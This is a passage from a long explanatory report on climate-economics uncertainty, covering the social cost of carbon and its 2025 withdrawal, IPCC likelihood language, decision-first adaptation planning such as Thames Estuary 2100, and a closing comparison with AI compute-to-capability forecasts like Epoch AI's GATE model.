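They also traced the increase step by step, which the modules made easy. They started from the 2016 version of DICE, which gave $44. New climate and socioeconomic modules, with a 3% near-term discount rate, raised the estimate to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the near-term rate to 2% raised it to $185. That last change multiplied the estimate by 2.3, while each of the earlier two multiplied it by about 1.35. They defended the 2% rate by citing the fall in real interest rates over recent decades and a survey of economists.

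Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185 and agriculture for $84. The range for agriculture is much wider, from a benefit of $23 to a loss of $263, compared with $39 to $165 for deaths, because researchers know much less about how warming and carbon dioxide together will affect harvests and food prices. Energy use adds $9 and sea-level rise only $2, partly because coastal regions in the model adapt optimally.

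In 2023 the EPA estimated the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190 with a near-term discount rate of 2%, $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the Congressional Research Service gives a range of $140 to $380 across the same rates. The EPA had built a modular framework much like GIVE, but it used three sets of damage estimates and averaged them with equal weights. The earlier objection to equal weighting therefore applied again, but only to the damage step.

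In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,800 published estimates, surveyed experts about how models should be built, and used machine learning to estimate what the literature would have found if its models had matched the experts' views. Their average was $283 a tonne, with the middle half of the distribution between $97 and $369. Their method allows for many more differences in model structure than GIVE does, but it can't correct for harms that almost nobody has modelled, and its weights depend on which experts answered the survey.

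### The withdrawal in 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group a second time by executive order, calling the calculation politicised and citing its "logical deficiencies". He withdrew all its estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from federal decisions.

That May, Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it. Where court rulings obliged an agency to count tonnes of emissions, he said it should not convert them into money, because the uncertainties "are too great". He argued that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead the public when agencies set them against more concrete costs. The uncertainties he listed included future growth, population,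 technology, the link between warming and economic harm, and the discount rate.

Most of that list also appears in the group's 2010 document. The officials had responded by publishing a range they called provisional, while Clark concluded that agencies should publish no value at all. One item on his list, whether and to what degree greenhouse gases are changing the climate, is different. The size of some regional changes is uncertain, but the IPCC considers it unequivocal that human activity has warmed the planet.

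Clark has a point that a single central figure can hide how uncertain it is. The critics reply that leaving the value out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as setting it to zero, which the judges rejected in 2008. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and avoids 20 million tonnes of emissions, so that it breaks even if each tonne does $50 of harm. The climate benefit would be $420 million at the 2010 central value, about $1 billion at the 2021 interim value and $3.8 billion at the EPA's 2023 value. With no value, the analysis would include the rule's cost but no climate benefit, although nearly all of the range that Rennert and colleagues published lies above $50 per tonne.

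A harm can be uncertain and still have a large expected value. When the worst outcomes are much further from the most likely outcome than the best ones are, as is the case here, the average harm is higher than the most likely harm. Someone who distrusts these averages has reason to report the whole range, or to use a more cautious estimate and explain why.

Researchers have continued to revise the number since the withdrawal. A 2026 review by Future Earth, the Earth League and the World Climate Research Programme concluded that earlier work had substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon, according to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that the ocean study by Bastien-Olvera and colleagues nearly doubled a starting figure of $51 a tonne from a model called RICE50+. The US interim value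 was also $51 but came from different models. Clark's memorandum applies only to federal agencies. State governments have used the estimates in their own rules, and so have environmental agencies in Germany, Canada and Mexico.

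## How climate scientists communicate a widening range

The US officials who calculated the social cost of carbon reduced 45 distributions to four numbers because regulators could not use more. The IPCC faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its authors assess thousands of studies, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The authors use a fixed vocabulary for certainty and present some results in formats that cover only part of the chain at a time.

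### Two scales for certainty

The IPCC's working groups once used different terms. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), in the 2007 assessment the physical science group mostly gave likelihoods, while the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out common rules for both. The likelihood scale turns probabilities into words:

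| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so "likely" covers any probability from about 66% to 100%. Authors are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

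The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and does not use percentages. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then choose a level that reflects both.

Authors are meant to combine the confidence and likelihood scales according to how much they know. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they say only that. If they know only the direction of a change or its rough size, they give a confidence level where they can. If they can defend a range or a probability, they add a likelihood. They should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then needn't state the confidence. In practice, teams in the 2013–2014 assessment combined the scales in different ways and did not always explain how. Readers of "likely (medium confidence)" have no rule for how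 much to discount the 66% minimum probability that "likely" denotes.

The IPCC's 2013 report used the scale when it stated that warming by 2081–2100 "is projected to likely be in the ranges derived from" the CMIP5 models. For RCP8.5, the range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the 1986–2005 average. A note explained that these were the models' 5–95% ranges, which would normally contain 90% of outcomes. The report called them only "likely" to allow for additional uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models.

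The word "likely" makes a large difference. If warming follows a bell curve centred on 3.7 °C and the range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C holds 90% of outcomes, the chance of more than 4.8 °C is 5%. If the range holds only 66%, that chance is 17%, and the 90% range widens to 1.8 to 5.6 °C. An engineer who overlooks the word may plan for a 1-in-20 risk when the assessed risk could be 1 in 6.

Likelihood words can also mislead when a conclusion depends on several steps. If three independent steps are each "likely" at 66%, the probability that all three hold is 29%, which the IPCC would call "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to evaluate a finding separately from any finding it depends on. An effect can be nearly certain once its cause occurs, even if the cause is doubtful.

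### How readers interpret the words

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu, with Broomell and Por, tested whether readers understand the scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, they asked 223 people to read sentences from the 2007 report and say what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed from the IPCC's definitions even among participants who had the definitions in front of them.

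The larger test covered more than 10,000 people in 25 samples, across 24 countries and 17 languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence described it as "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. Fordham University's news site, Fordham Now, reports that only a small minority read this as more than 90%, and most put it at around 70%. If a conclusion depends on three independent steps that are each 90% likely, and a reader takes each as 70%, the conclusion appears to have a 34% chance of being true instead of 73%.

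Some participants saw the numerical range printed beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers matched the IPCC's definitions more often, and the rate of correct readings doubled for the most extreme terms. The improvement held across languages. Some answers still did not match, and the study measured how people interpreted the terms, which does not necessarily change what they do.

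Budescu told the science news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message because people would underestimate both the likelihood and the severity of some events. Budescu (2016) later proposed to the IPCC that authors print numbers beside the likelihood words and narrow the ranges where the data allow. For example, "likely" might mean 60–85% by default and 65–75% in a particular sentence. The IPCC has kept its overlapping categories. Its 2021 report prints numerical ranges for many quantities but defines the likelihood words in a footnote.

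### Whether ranges cost trust

Scientists may hesitate to publish a wide range because they fear people will stop believing them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw a single figure, some a figure with a range, and some a figure with a sentence saying it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

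| What participants saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. In a pooled analysis of four of the experiments, a range slightly lowered trust in the number, but the sentence had more than three times the effect. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment figure. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. Calling it "estimated" had no clear effect, which suggests that this common journalistic hedge conveys very little to readers.

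These experiments were about present or past facts, but climate projections are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a COVID-19 hospital rate of 17% with a range of 10 to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared current deaths with projected deaths, and the range again had a minimal effect. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary result in which a range around projected COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists.

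The closest evidence on climate is a survey experiment on sea-level rise with 1,174 American adults, described in Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Lauren Howe, a social psychologist, and her colleagues told some participants to expect about 4 feet of rise over the next century. Others also read that it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The full range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But when participants also read that storm surge could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, the share was 4.9 points lower than among people who saw only the single figure. The pattern did not vary by education or party.

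All of this evidence measures what people say just after reading a short message, so it can't show what happens when a political opponent spends months exploiting the same range. It does consistently show that people tolerate bounded uncertainty much better than unbounded uncertainty. This makes the cascade awkward to describe, because the later links are where scientists most often cannot give bounds. A communicator who drops the storm-surge sentence keeps the audience's trust but leaves out a real hazard.

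### Why the published range may be too narrow

Even a clearly worded range may be too narrow. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) ran 408 versions of a climate model that differed in uncertain parameters. When carbon dioxide doubled, the change in average winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% loss to a 20% gain. They had explored only some of the possible parameters and starting conditions, so they expected further experiments to widen the range and called it a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty".

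They also denied that the number of runs near a value indicates how probable it is. One parameter in such models is the speed at which ice falls through clouds, but modellers can equally well use its inverse, the time the ice stays up. Suppose the speed could be anything from half to twice its standard value. If modellers sample speeds evenly, two thirds of the runs have ice falling faster than the standard. If they sample times evenly, only one third do, though the physics is the same. They also thought that weighting the models by their fit to observations would not help, because all of the models are too far from the real climate for differences in fit to mean much.

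This argument is strongest for regional rainfall. For global temperature, Stainforth and colleagues accepted that simpler methods support the model results, and in 2021 the IPCC used other evidence to publish a range narrower than the spread of the CMIP6 models. Modellers have since added processes that Stainforth and colleagues criticised as missing in 2007, including, in many models, the carbon cycle. But Stainforth (2024) still calls any probability distribution across models "fundamentally arbitrary", because nobody has defined the space of possible models from which to sample. With the lower bound he proposes instead, a water company would know which futures it can't dismiss, but not how much further to prepare.

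Group judgement can narrow a range too. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that teams tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it and stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest members write down their own assessments before the discussion. They also say experts underestimate the uncertainty caused by an incomplete understanding of the system, and encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution.

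Sea level is the best-known example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s and said that this excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, and three colleagues objected in *Science* that year that the pursuit of consensus had drawn attention to the numbers and away from the excluded changes in the ice. The format made it easy to misread 59 cm as the worst case. Consensus can also err in the other direction. The IPCC's 2013 range for climate sensitivity was wider than later evidence supported.

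### Impacts at fixed levels of warming

Researchers can keep the cascade readable by splitting it at global temperature. They report a region's climate at 1.5, 2 or 3 °C of global warming instead of in a particular year, such as 2080. For the 2 °C level, they find the 20-year period in each model run when global warming averages 2 °C, take the regional climate from those years, and compare the models.

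Suppose one model projects 2 °C of global warming by 2080 and another projects 4 °C, and a region warms 1.4 times as fast as the globe in the first and 1.5 times as fast in the second. In 2080 the region is 2.8 °C warmer in the first model and 6.0 °C warmer in the second. When each model reaches 2 °C of global warming, the region is 2.8 °C warmer in the first and 3.0 °C warmer in the second. Most of the disagreement was about how fast the planet warms, and comparing the models at the same level of global warming sets that question aside. Hausfather and colleagues recommended this method in 2022 for that reason to researchers using models that run too hot.

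In the IPCC's 2021 report, extreme heat that occurred once a decade before industrialisation occurs about 4 times a decade at 1.5 °C of warming, 5.6 times at 2 °C and 9.4 times at 4 °C.

But the uncertainty that the method removes comes back when someone needs a date. At the present rate of about 0.27 °C per decade, human-caused warming would reach 2 °C around 2048, and at 0.20 °C per decade it would take until the mid-2050s. The date also affects the harm, because a country that reaches 2 °C in 2090 may be richer and better prepared than one that reaches it in 2048. Some impacts lag far behind temperature. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 2 °C, so most of that rise would come after the year the world first reaches 2 °C. The method also doesn't settle disagreements about regional patterns, such as whether a monsoon gets wetter.

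### Burning embers

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, first published in 2001, also uses global temperature as its scale. Each of its five bars represents a reason for concern: threatened ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, the unequal distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large abrupt changes such as ice-sheet collapse. As warming increases, each bar changes from white, for no detectable risk, to yellow and then red. In 2014 the IPCC added purple for very high risk.

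Critics said readers couldn't trace how the authors had placed the transitions between colours, and that a smooth gradient hid any disagreement among them. Later authors used more formal methods to collect expert judgements, and they now publish a range and a confidence level for each transition. In the 2022 report, the risk to threatened ecosystems and cultures changes from high to very high at a median of 1.5 °C of warming, with a range of 1.2 to 2.0 °C and high confidence. For extreme weather, the median for the same transition is 2 °C, with medium confidence.

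All five bars reached very high risk in that report, compared with two in 2014. New evidence explains part of the change, but a different panel of experts might also draw the lines elsewhere. Deciding how much loss counts as "very high" is partly a value judgement, which more data on coral reefs would not settle. The diagram also leaves out how vulnerable people are. To address this, the IPCC drew separate bars for SSP1 and SSP3 in a 2019 report on land. Food insecurity becomes a high risk at lower warming in SSP3, where people are poorer and countries trade less.

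### Physical storylines

The first two formats show risk rising with average warming, but a city may be more concerned about a single week of extreme weather. A physical climate storyline describes one plausible event or sequence of events in detail, without giving its probability. It differs from the social storylines behind emissions scenarios. *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson, 2024) explains that the approach focuses on causes and on the hazards that matter most to people.

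A common method starts with a real event, such as Europe's 2003 heatwave. Researchers keep the weather pattern, raise the temperature of the sea and the air, and simulate the event again. They can then estimate how many people would need hospital care or how much of the harvest would fail. The method relies on scientists understanding the effects of heat and moisture better than changes in wind patterns. Air holds about 7% more water for each degree of warming, so a storm that once dropped 200 mm of rain would drop about 229 mm in air 2 °C warmer, if nothing else about it changed.

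That last condition is also the main weakness. If warming shifts the storm track, the storm may never arrive, or a worse one may. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues note that nobody can check these alternative events against observations. Researchers also build storylines in very different ways, and each storyline covers only the event or region its designers chose. Some groups reduce the dependence on climate models by asking experts which changes in circulation are plausible, including changes the models don't produce.

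A storyline can describe an extreme outcome that a consensus range leaves out. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It separately described how unstable ice sheets could bring the rise close to 2 metres, a possibility it could not rule out. A port authority can use 2 metres as its worst case, but without a probability it can't calculate whether a higher wall is worth the cost. A vivid account of a flood may also lead people to overestimate its likelihood, as many did with RCP8.5.

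## Starting from the decision instead of the projection

A port authority can work out how high the sea must be to flood its quays without knowing the probability of a 2-metre rise in sea level. The calculation requires a survey of the quays and a record of the tides, but no climate model. Since the late 2000s, several groups of researchers have built planning methods around this kind of calculation. They first look for the conditions under which a plan fails, then ask how likely those conditions are.

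### Why the full chain produced vague advice

A planner who works from emissions scenarios down to a river model ends up with a range of possible flows. Casey Brown, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, summed up the typical finding in a set of slides, *Decision Scaling*, as "The impacts could be very bad … or not." Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012) note in *Decision scaling* that one end of such a range may call for no action and the other for very costly works.

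Robert Wilby, the Loughborough University geographer who drew the widening pyramid with Suraje Dessai, counted what such studies led to in a 2012 analysis for the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. *Climate change impacts on freshwater and urban environments* (Wilby, 2014) reproduces the results. Its table sorts 28 assessments by how they treated the future climate and what they did about adaptation. "Low-regret" measures, such as fixing leaking pipes, are worth taking whatever the climate does. Half counts in the table are presumably assessments that fitted two columns.

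| Treatment of the future climate | No options analysed | Low-regret measures | Adaptive management | Precaution | Cost-benefit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model scenarios | 5 | 10½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity test | 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2½ |
| Qualitative description | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 19 assessments that started from scenarios, more than four in five either analysed no options or recommended low-regret measures. Only two compared costs and benefits, versus 2½ of the six that tested how sensitive a system was to changes in climate. These counts don't prove that the method caused the difference, since six is a small sample and people may have chosen a sensitivity test because they already had a specific project to assess. Low-regret advice is often good, but a town doesn't need climate models to learn that it should fix its pipes, and that advice doesn't help it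 decide whether to build a dam.

### Beginning with today's problems

In 2009 Dessai, Mike Hulme, Robert Lempert and Roger Pielke Jr. argued that people can adapt without accurate climate predictions, just as engineers write building codes for earthquakes that nobody can predict. Wilby and Dessai set out steps for doing this in their 2010 paper. Planners start with the harm that today's weather does, along with other pressures such as population growth. They then list measures that would reduce this harm and that people can afford and will accept. Finally, if the project will last long enough for future climate to matter, they test the measures against a range of possible climates. CCORAL's *Robust decisions*, part of an online planning tool for the Caribbean, recommends the same approach.

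Shanghai's flooding is an example of why a study should consider other pressures from the start. Wilby describes how waterlogging there increased even though the city expanded its storm sewers. Over 60 years, the city lost 270 km of natural drainage channels, buildings and roads covered farmland, and rainfall patterns shifted. A study that began with rainfall projections for 2080 could easily have missed most of this.

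In Yemen, the wide range of the projections was an obstacle to planning. For one river basin, Wilby's chart of projected changes in runoff for the 2050s has an axis from −30% to +100%. Instead of relying on these projections, he tested temperature increases of up to 4 °C and rainfall changes from −40% to +20%, and mapped the places where flash floods, soil erosion and crop growth reacted most. He then kept only the sites near a cluster of villages and within a kilometre of a dirt road. This gave him a list of places to start work that did not depend on knowing whether Yemen would get wetter or drier.

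### Decision scaling, worked through on a reservoir

Decision scaling makes this order of work more formal. Suppose a river feeds a town's reservoir. The river brings 100 million cubic metres of water in an average year, with a standard deviation of 15 million, and the town runs short in any year that brings less than 65 million.

1. The planners choose a performance measure and a failure threshold. They use reliability, the share of years without a shortage, and agree with the town that anything below 95% is unacceptable. If yearly inflow follows a bell curve, reliability today is 99%.
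2. They vary the climate over a wide grid. They combine warming of 0 to 4 °C with rainfall changes of −10% to +5%, without asking how likely any combination is.
3. They calculate performance at each point of the grid, which gives a response surface. Here average inflow falls by 4% for each degree of warming and changes by 2% for each 1% change in rainfall.
4. They mark the points where the plan fails, in bold below.

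| Warming | Rainfall −10% | Rainfall −5% | No change | Rainfall +5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | **84%** | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 °C | **77%** | **92%** | 98% | 100% |
| 2 °C | **68%** | **87%** | 96% | 99% |
| 3 °C | **58%** | **81%** | **94%** | 99% |
| 4 °C | **47%** | **73%** | **90%** | 97% |

Reliability stays at 95% as long as average inflow is at least 65 + 1.645 × 15, or 89.7 million cubic metres. The plan therefore fails when

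$$\Delta P < 2\,\Delta T-5.2$$

where Δ*P* is the change in rainfall in per cent and Δ*T* the warming in °C. With 2 °C of warming, the town can tolerate a loss of about 1% of its rainfall. With 4 °C it needs almost 3% more rain than today.

5. Only now do the planners bring in climate projections. They plot each one on the grid and count how many land where the plan fails.

Suppose 5 of 20 projections for the 2050s fall below the failure line. The planners can test remedies on the same grid. If the town fixes its pipes and can manage on 60 million cubic metres, the line moves down by 2.5 percentage points of rainfall at every temperature. If two of the five failing projections lie between the old and new lines, the repairs would prevent failure in those two. When new projections come out, the planners only have to plot them on the grid.

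This changes the question from what the climate will be to whether it is more likely to favour one decision or another. Brown and colleagues write the choice as minimising the expected loss

$$r(d)=\sum_i L(d,\theta_i)\,\Pr(\theta_i)$$

where *d* is a decision, θᵢ a group of future climates and *L* the loss. If the loss is 1 when the plan fails and 0 when it doesn't, the sum is simply the probability of a climate in which the plan fails. Ideally they would adjust that probability for how well the models predict, but nobody can measure that yet. They therefore call the result a subjective weighting of the risks, useful perhaps as a "tie breaker".

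Their own example used the reservoirs that supply Boston. They generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows, cut them into 50-year periods and found that average inflow explained 98% of the variance in reliability between periods. They therefore used only temperature and rainfall as inputs to the response surface. They then plotted 39 projections on it, all for one emissions scenario. In each of four periods up to 2100, the chance that reliability would fall below 95% was under 15%, so they concluded that the evidence did not call for immediate action. Reliability fell far below the threshold under one projection, and they advised planners to keep watching for that outcome.

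The water supply failed under projections with moderately high warming and little extra rain, not under the hottest ones. Planners commonly pick the most extreme climates to bracket the uncertainty, and doing that here could have missed the dangerous ones. The example is not a forecast for Boston, because it assumes a demand of 300 million gallons a day and the city uses much less.

### A flood allowance and the Great Lakes

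Under guidance from 2006, British flood planners were to add 20% to peak river flows for any date between 2025 and 2115, anywhere in Britain (Reynard, Crooks and colleagues, 2010, *Regionalised impacts of climate change on flood flows*). *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies* (Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues, 2010) tested this rule in the same way on two contrasting river catchments. It first calculated how peak flows would respond to a wide range of climate changes, then counted the projections that would raise flows by more than 20%. The allowance covered most of the projections sampled for the 2080s, but some regional ones exceeded it.

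Separating the river's response from the climate change shows that two rivers with the same weather can need different allowances, because a clay catchment sheds heavy rain quickly while chalk soaks up much of it. The British government later replaced the single allowance with regional ones. In *Probabilistic impacts of climate change on flood frequency using response surfaces I*, Kay, Crooks and colleagues reused typical response surfaces with the probabilities from UKCP09, so they didn't have to rerun the river models for every new set of projections.

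The International Joint Commission, through which the United States and Canada manage shared waters, wanted to revise the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. The Upper Great Lakes study had to satisfy many groups, so researchers asked shipping companies, power producers, shoreline owners and others which lake levels they could tolerate and which would do severe, lasting damage. Brown and colleagues report that only some of these thresholds came from economic estimates. The study then compared release plans by how often they would lead to severe levels across a wide range of water supplies. In 2012 it recommended continued monitoring and a new plan, which the commission put into effect in 2015. It also found that releases from Superior could do little about extreme levels on Lakes Michigan and Huron.

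Those two lakes, which share one water level, fell to a record low in January 2013 and reached record monthly highs in 2020. Many earlier projections had pointed mainly to falling levels, and anyone who had prepared only for those would have been badly placed in 2020. This is only one episode, but it supports testing plans against both high and low levels.

### Robust decision making

Decision scaling works best when a few climate variables explain most of a system's performance. Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for cases where many other things are uncertain too. Analysts test each candidate strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures that differ in climate, population, prices and whether projects finish on time. They then use a search algorithm to look for the combination of conditions that the failures share, change the strategy to deal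 with that combination, and test it again.

Analysts often compare strategies by regret, which is how much worse a strategy performs than the best one for the same future. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, including losses from water shortages.

| Strategy | Wetter | Slightly drier | Much drier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 200 | 110 |
| Build a dam now | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
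| Fix leaks and reserve land for a dam | 20 | 20 | 120 | 30 |

Fixing leaks and reserving land is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it is never very bad. Choosing it this way requires no probabilities, though they can still serve as a check at the end. If the climate will be either wetter or much drier, this strategy has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of the much drier climate is between 20% and 70%, so people who disagree widely about the odds could still agree on the plan.

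Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California, east of Los Angeles. They found that its existing plan became expensive mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less rain soaked into the groundwater, and the agency lost much of its imported water, all at the same time. The agency could watch for that combination without a forecast of local rainfall in 2040.

### Adaptation pathways and the Thames

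In these examples the planners choose once. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues developed adaptation pathways for decisions that people can take in stages. They work out each measure's tipping point, which is the amount of change beyond which it no longer meets its goals, and then which measures remain available. The resulting map looks like a metro map, with stations where planners can switch from one measure to another.

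A pathway depends on lead time as well as on tipping points. Suppose a barrier can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, work must begin when the rise reaches 45 cm. If it rises by 10 mm a year, work must begin at 30 cm. The trigger point, when planners have to act, therefore still depends on a projection, but one for the next 30 years rather than the whole century.

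The best-known example is London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, which protects 1.42 million people. Its designers matched each package of defences to the amount of sea-level rise it could handle and left the dates open to revision. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials update the plan every ten years and check indicators every five, such as the rate of sea-level rise, the condition of the defences and the number of homes.

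The first full review made the value of this clear. The sea in the estuary rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year over the whole period from 1911 to 2018, as University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes that followed:

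| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide the barrier's future | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Leading options | upgrade the barrier or build at Long Reach | all options open, with costs and benefits now closer |

The planners changed the dates without having to start again, and had not yet spent money on an option that had lost its lead.

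The barrier also illustrates the limits of the approach, because much of the strain on it comes from a change in how people use it, which no climate projection would have shown. Its gates close when forecasters expect a tide to overtop the river walls upstream, so higher walls mean fewer closures. But operators now also close the gates to reduce flooding from the river itself, including further upstream than the barrier's designers intended. In the winter of 2013–14 they closed them 50 times, mostly for that reason. The Environment Agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average and will change how it operates the barrier in 2035, because at the current rate it could not keep relying on the gates against North Sea surges up to 2070.

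In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070, according to Greenwich Wire (2026). IET's *Thames Barrier may need 20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives a cost of at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allows 30 years between the decision and a working replacement. If the officials are right and the work still takes that long, the government should have decided between 2020 and 2030. The 2040 deadline may include some slack, but an adaptive plan can still leave too little time when a structure wears out faster than reviewers expected. The Agency was already due to reassess all the options by 2030.

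### Objections

These methods need a system that someone can model and a threshold that people accept. Brown and colleagues say they chose 95% for Boston only because it was a typical target. In the invented reservoir, accepting 90% instead would move the failure line by 2.7 percentage points of rainfall, slightly more than fixing the leaks does. A water company can agree on a threshold with its customers and regulator, but a coastal city where some residents want a wall and others want to move inland may never agree on what counts as failure. The methods also help little where average climate explains little of the damage, as with flash floods in small basins, although planners learn this before they pay for projections.

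Choosing which variables go in the grid is also a judgement. Brown and colleagues kept year-to-year variability at its historical level, and noted that longer runs of dry years would lower reliability. In the invented example, if the standard deviation of yearly inflow grew from 15 to 18 million cubic metres, average inflow could fall by only about 5% before the plan failed, instead of 10%. A grid of average temperature and rainfall would not show this unless planners thought to add variability as another dimension.

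Planners who start from the decision still use projections in the last step, and the projections' faults remain. Brown and colleagues treated the 39 model runs as equally likely, although the models share code. The rates of sea-level rise in the updated Thames plan are similar to the IPCC's "likely" range, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), and up to a third of outcomes can fall outside that range. Starting from the decision does lower the precision that planners need. A utility that would act when the chance of failure is above 10% doesn't have to know whether it is 25% or 40%, but a utility with a 30% threshold does.

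*Community Resilience to Climate Change* points out that studies of this kind take a lot of work and generally apply to only one place. An assessment that starts from projections can cover a whole country, so a finance ministry that has to divide a national budget among hundreds of towns will probably still need one.

This approach fits global emissions policy least well. A town can treat the climate as given, but a treaty to cut emissions changes the hazard itself, and the countries that sign it would set very different thresholds. The 1.5 and 2 °C limits behind the carbon budgets work somewhat like failure thresholds, but governments had to negotiate them.

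Robust decision making carries over to AI better than decision scaling, because it compares strategies without needing an agreed threshold. In 1996 Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes tested emissions strategies under a wide range of assumptions about climate sensitivity, damage and the cost of cutting emissions. A strategy that began with moderate cuts and adjusted them as evidence arrived did better over much of that range than either of two fixed policies. They assumed a single decision-maker would see the evidence and respond to it, which is a much safer assumption for a water company than for nearly 200 governments.

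## How AI compute-to-capability models build their chain

Many AI forecasts run from investment to effective compute, then to capability, and then to economic effect. Each link has a rough counterpart in the climate chain.

| AI forecast | Climate projection | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Emissions | Investors want the compute, while nobody wants the emissions |
| Effective compute | Concentration | Chips wear out within a few years, while much carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
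| Capability | Global temperature | Capability has no agreed unit |
| Economic effect | Economic damage | Higher output pays for more investment |

Investment can change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. When spending grows fourfold a year, a one-year error in forecasting when the growth stops makes the forecast of the final level wrong by a factor of four.

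The middle links look alike mathematically. Radiative forcing rises with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, and many forecasters assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But climate scientists have a standard measure of temperature, while AI researchers have to choose between test scores, the length of tasks a system can finish and the share of jobs it can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

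Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built an early version of the chain in a 2020 draft report. She used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her colleague Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaced her single compute threshold with gradual automation, which raises output and speeds up research as it proceeds. Epoch AI's GATE model and the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, followed in 2025.

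### GATE, link by link

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model as an integrated assessment model. As in DICE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise people's welfare over time.

The planner can buy chips. If *Q* is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, then

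$$\dot Q = I_q H-\delta_Q Q$$

where *H* is the number of operations a year that one dollar buys, *I*_q is spending at normal prices, and δ_Q is the share of chips lost each year, 30% by default. Chip factories take years to build, so rapid expansion costs extra. The planner actually pays

$$I_Q=\frac{Q}{\chi a_Q H}\left[\left(\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q}+1\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

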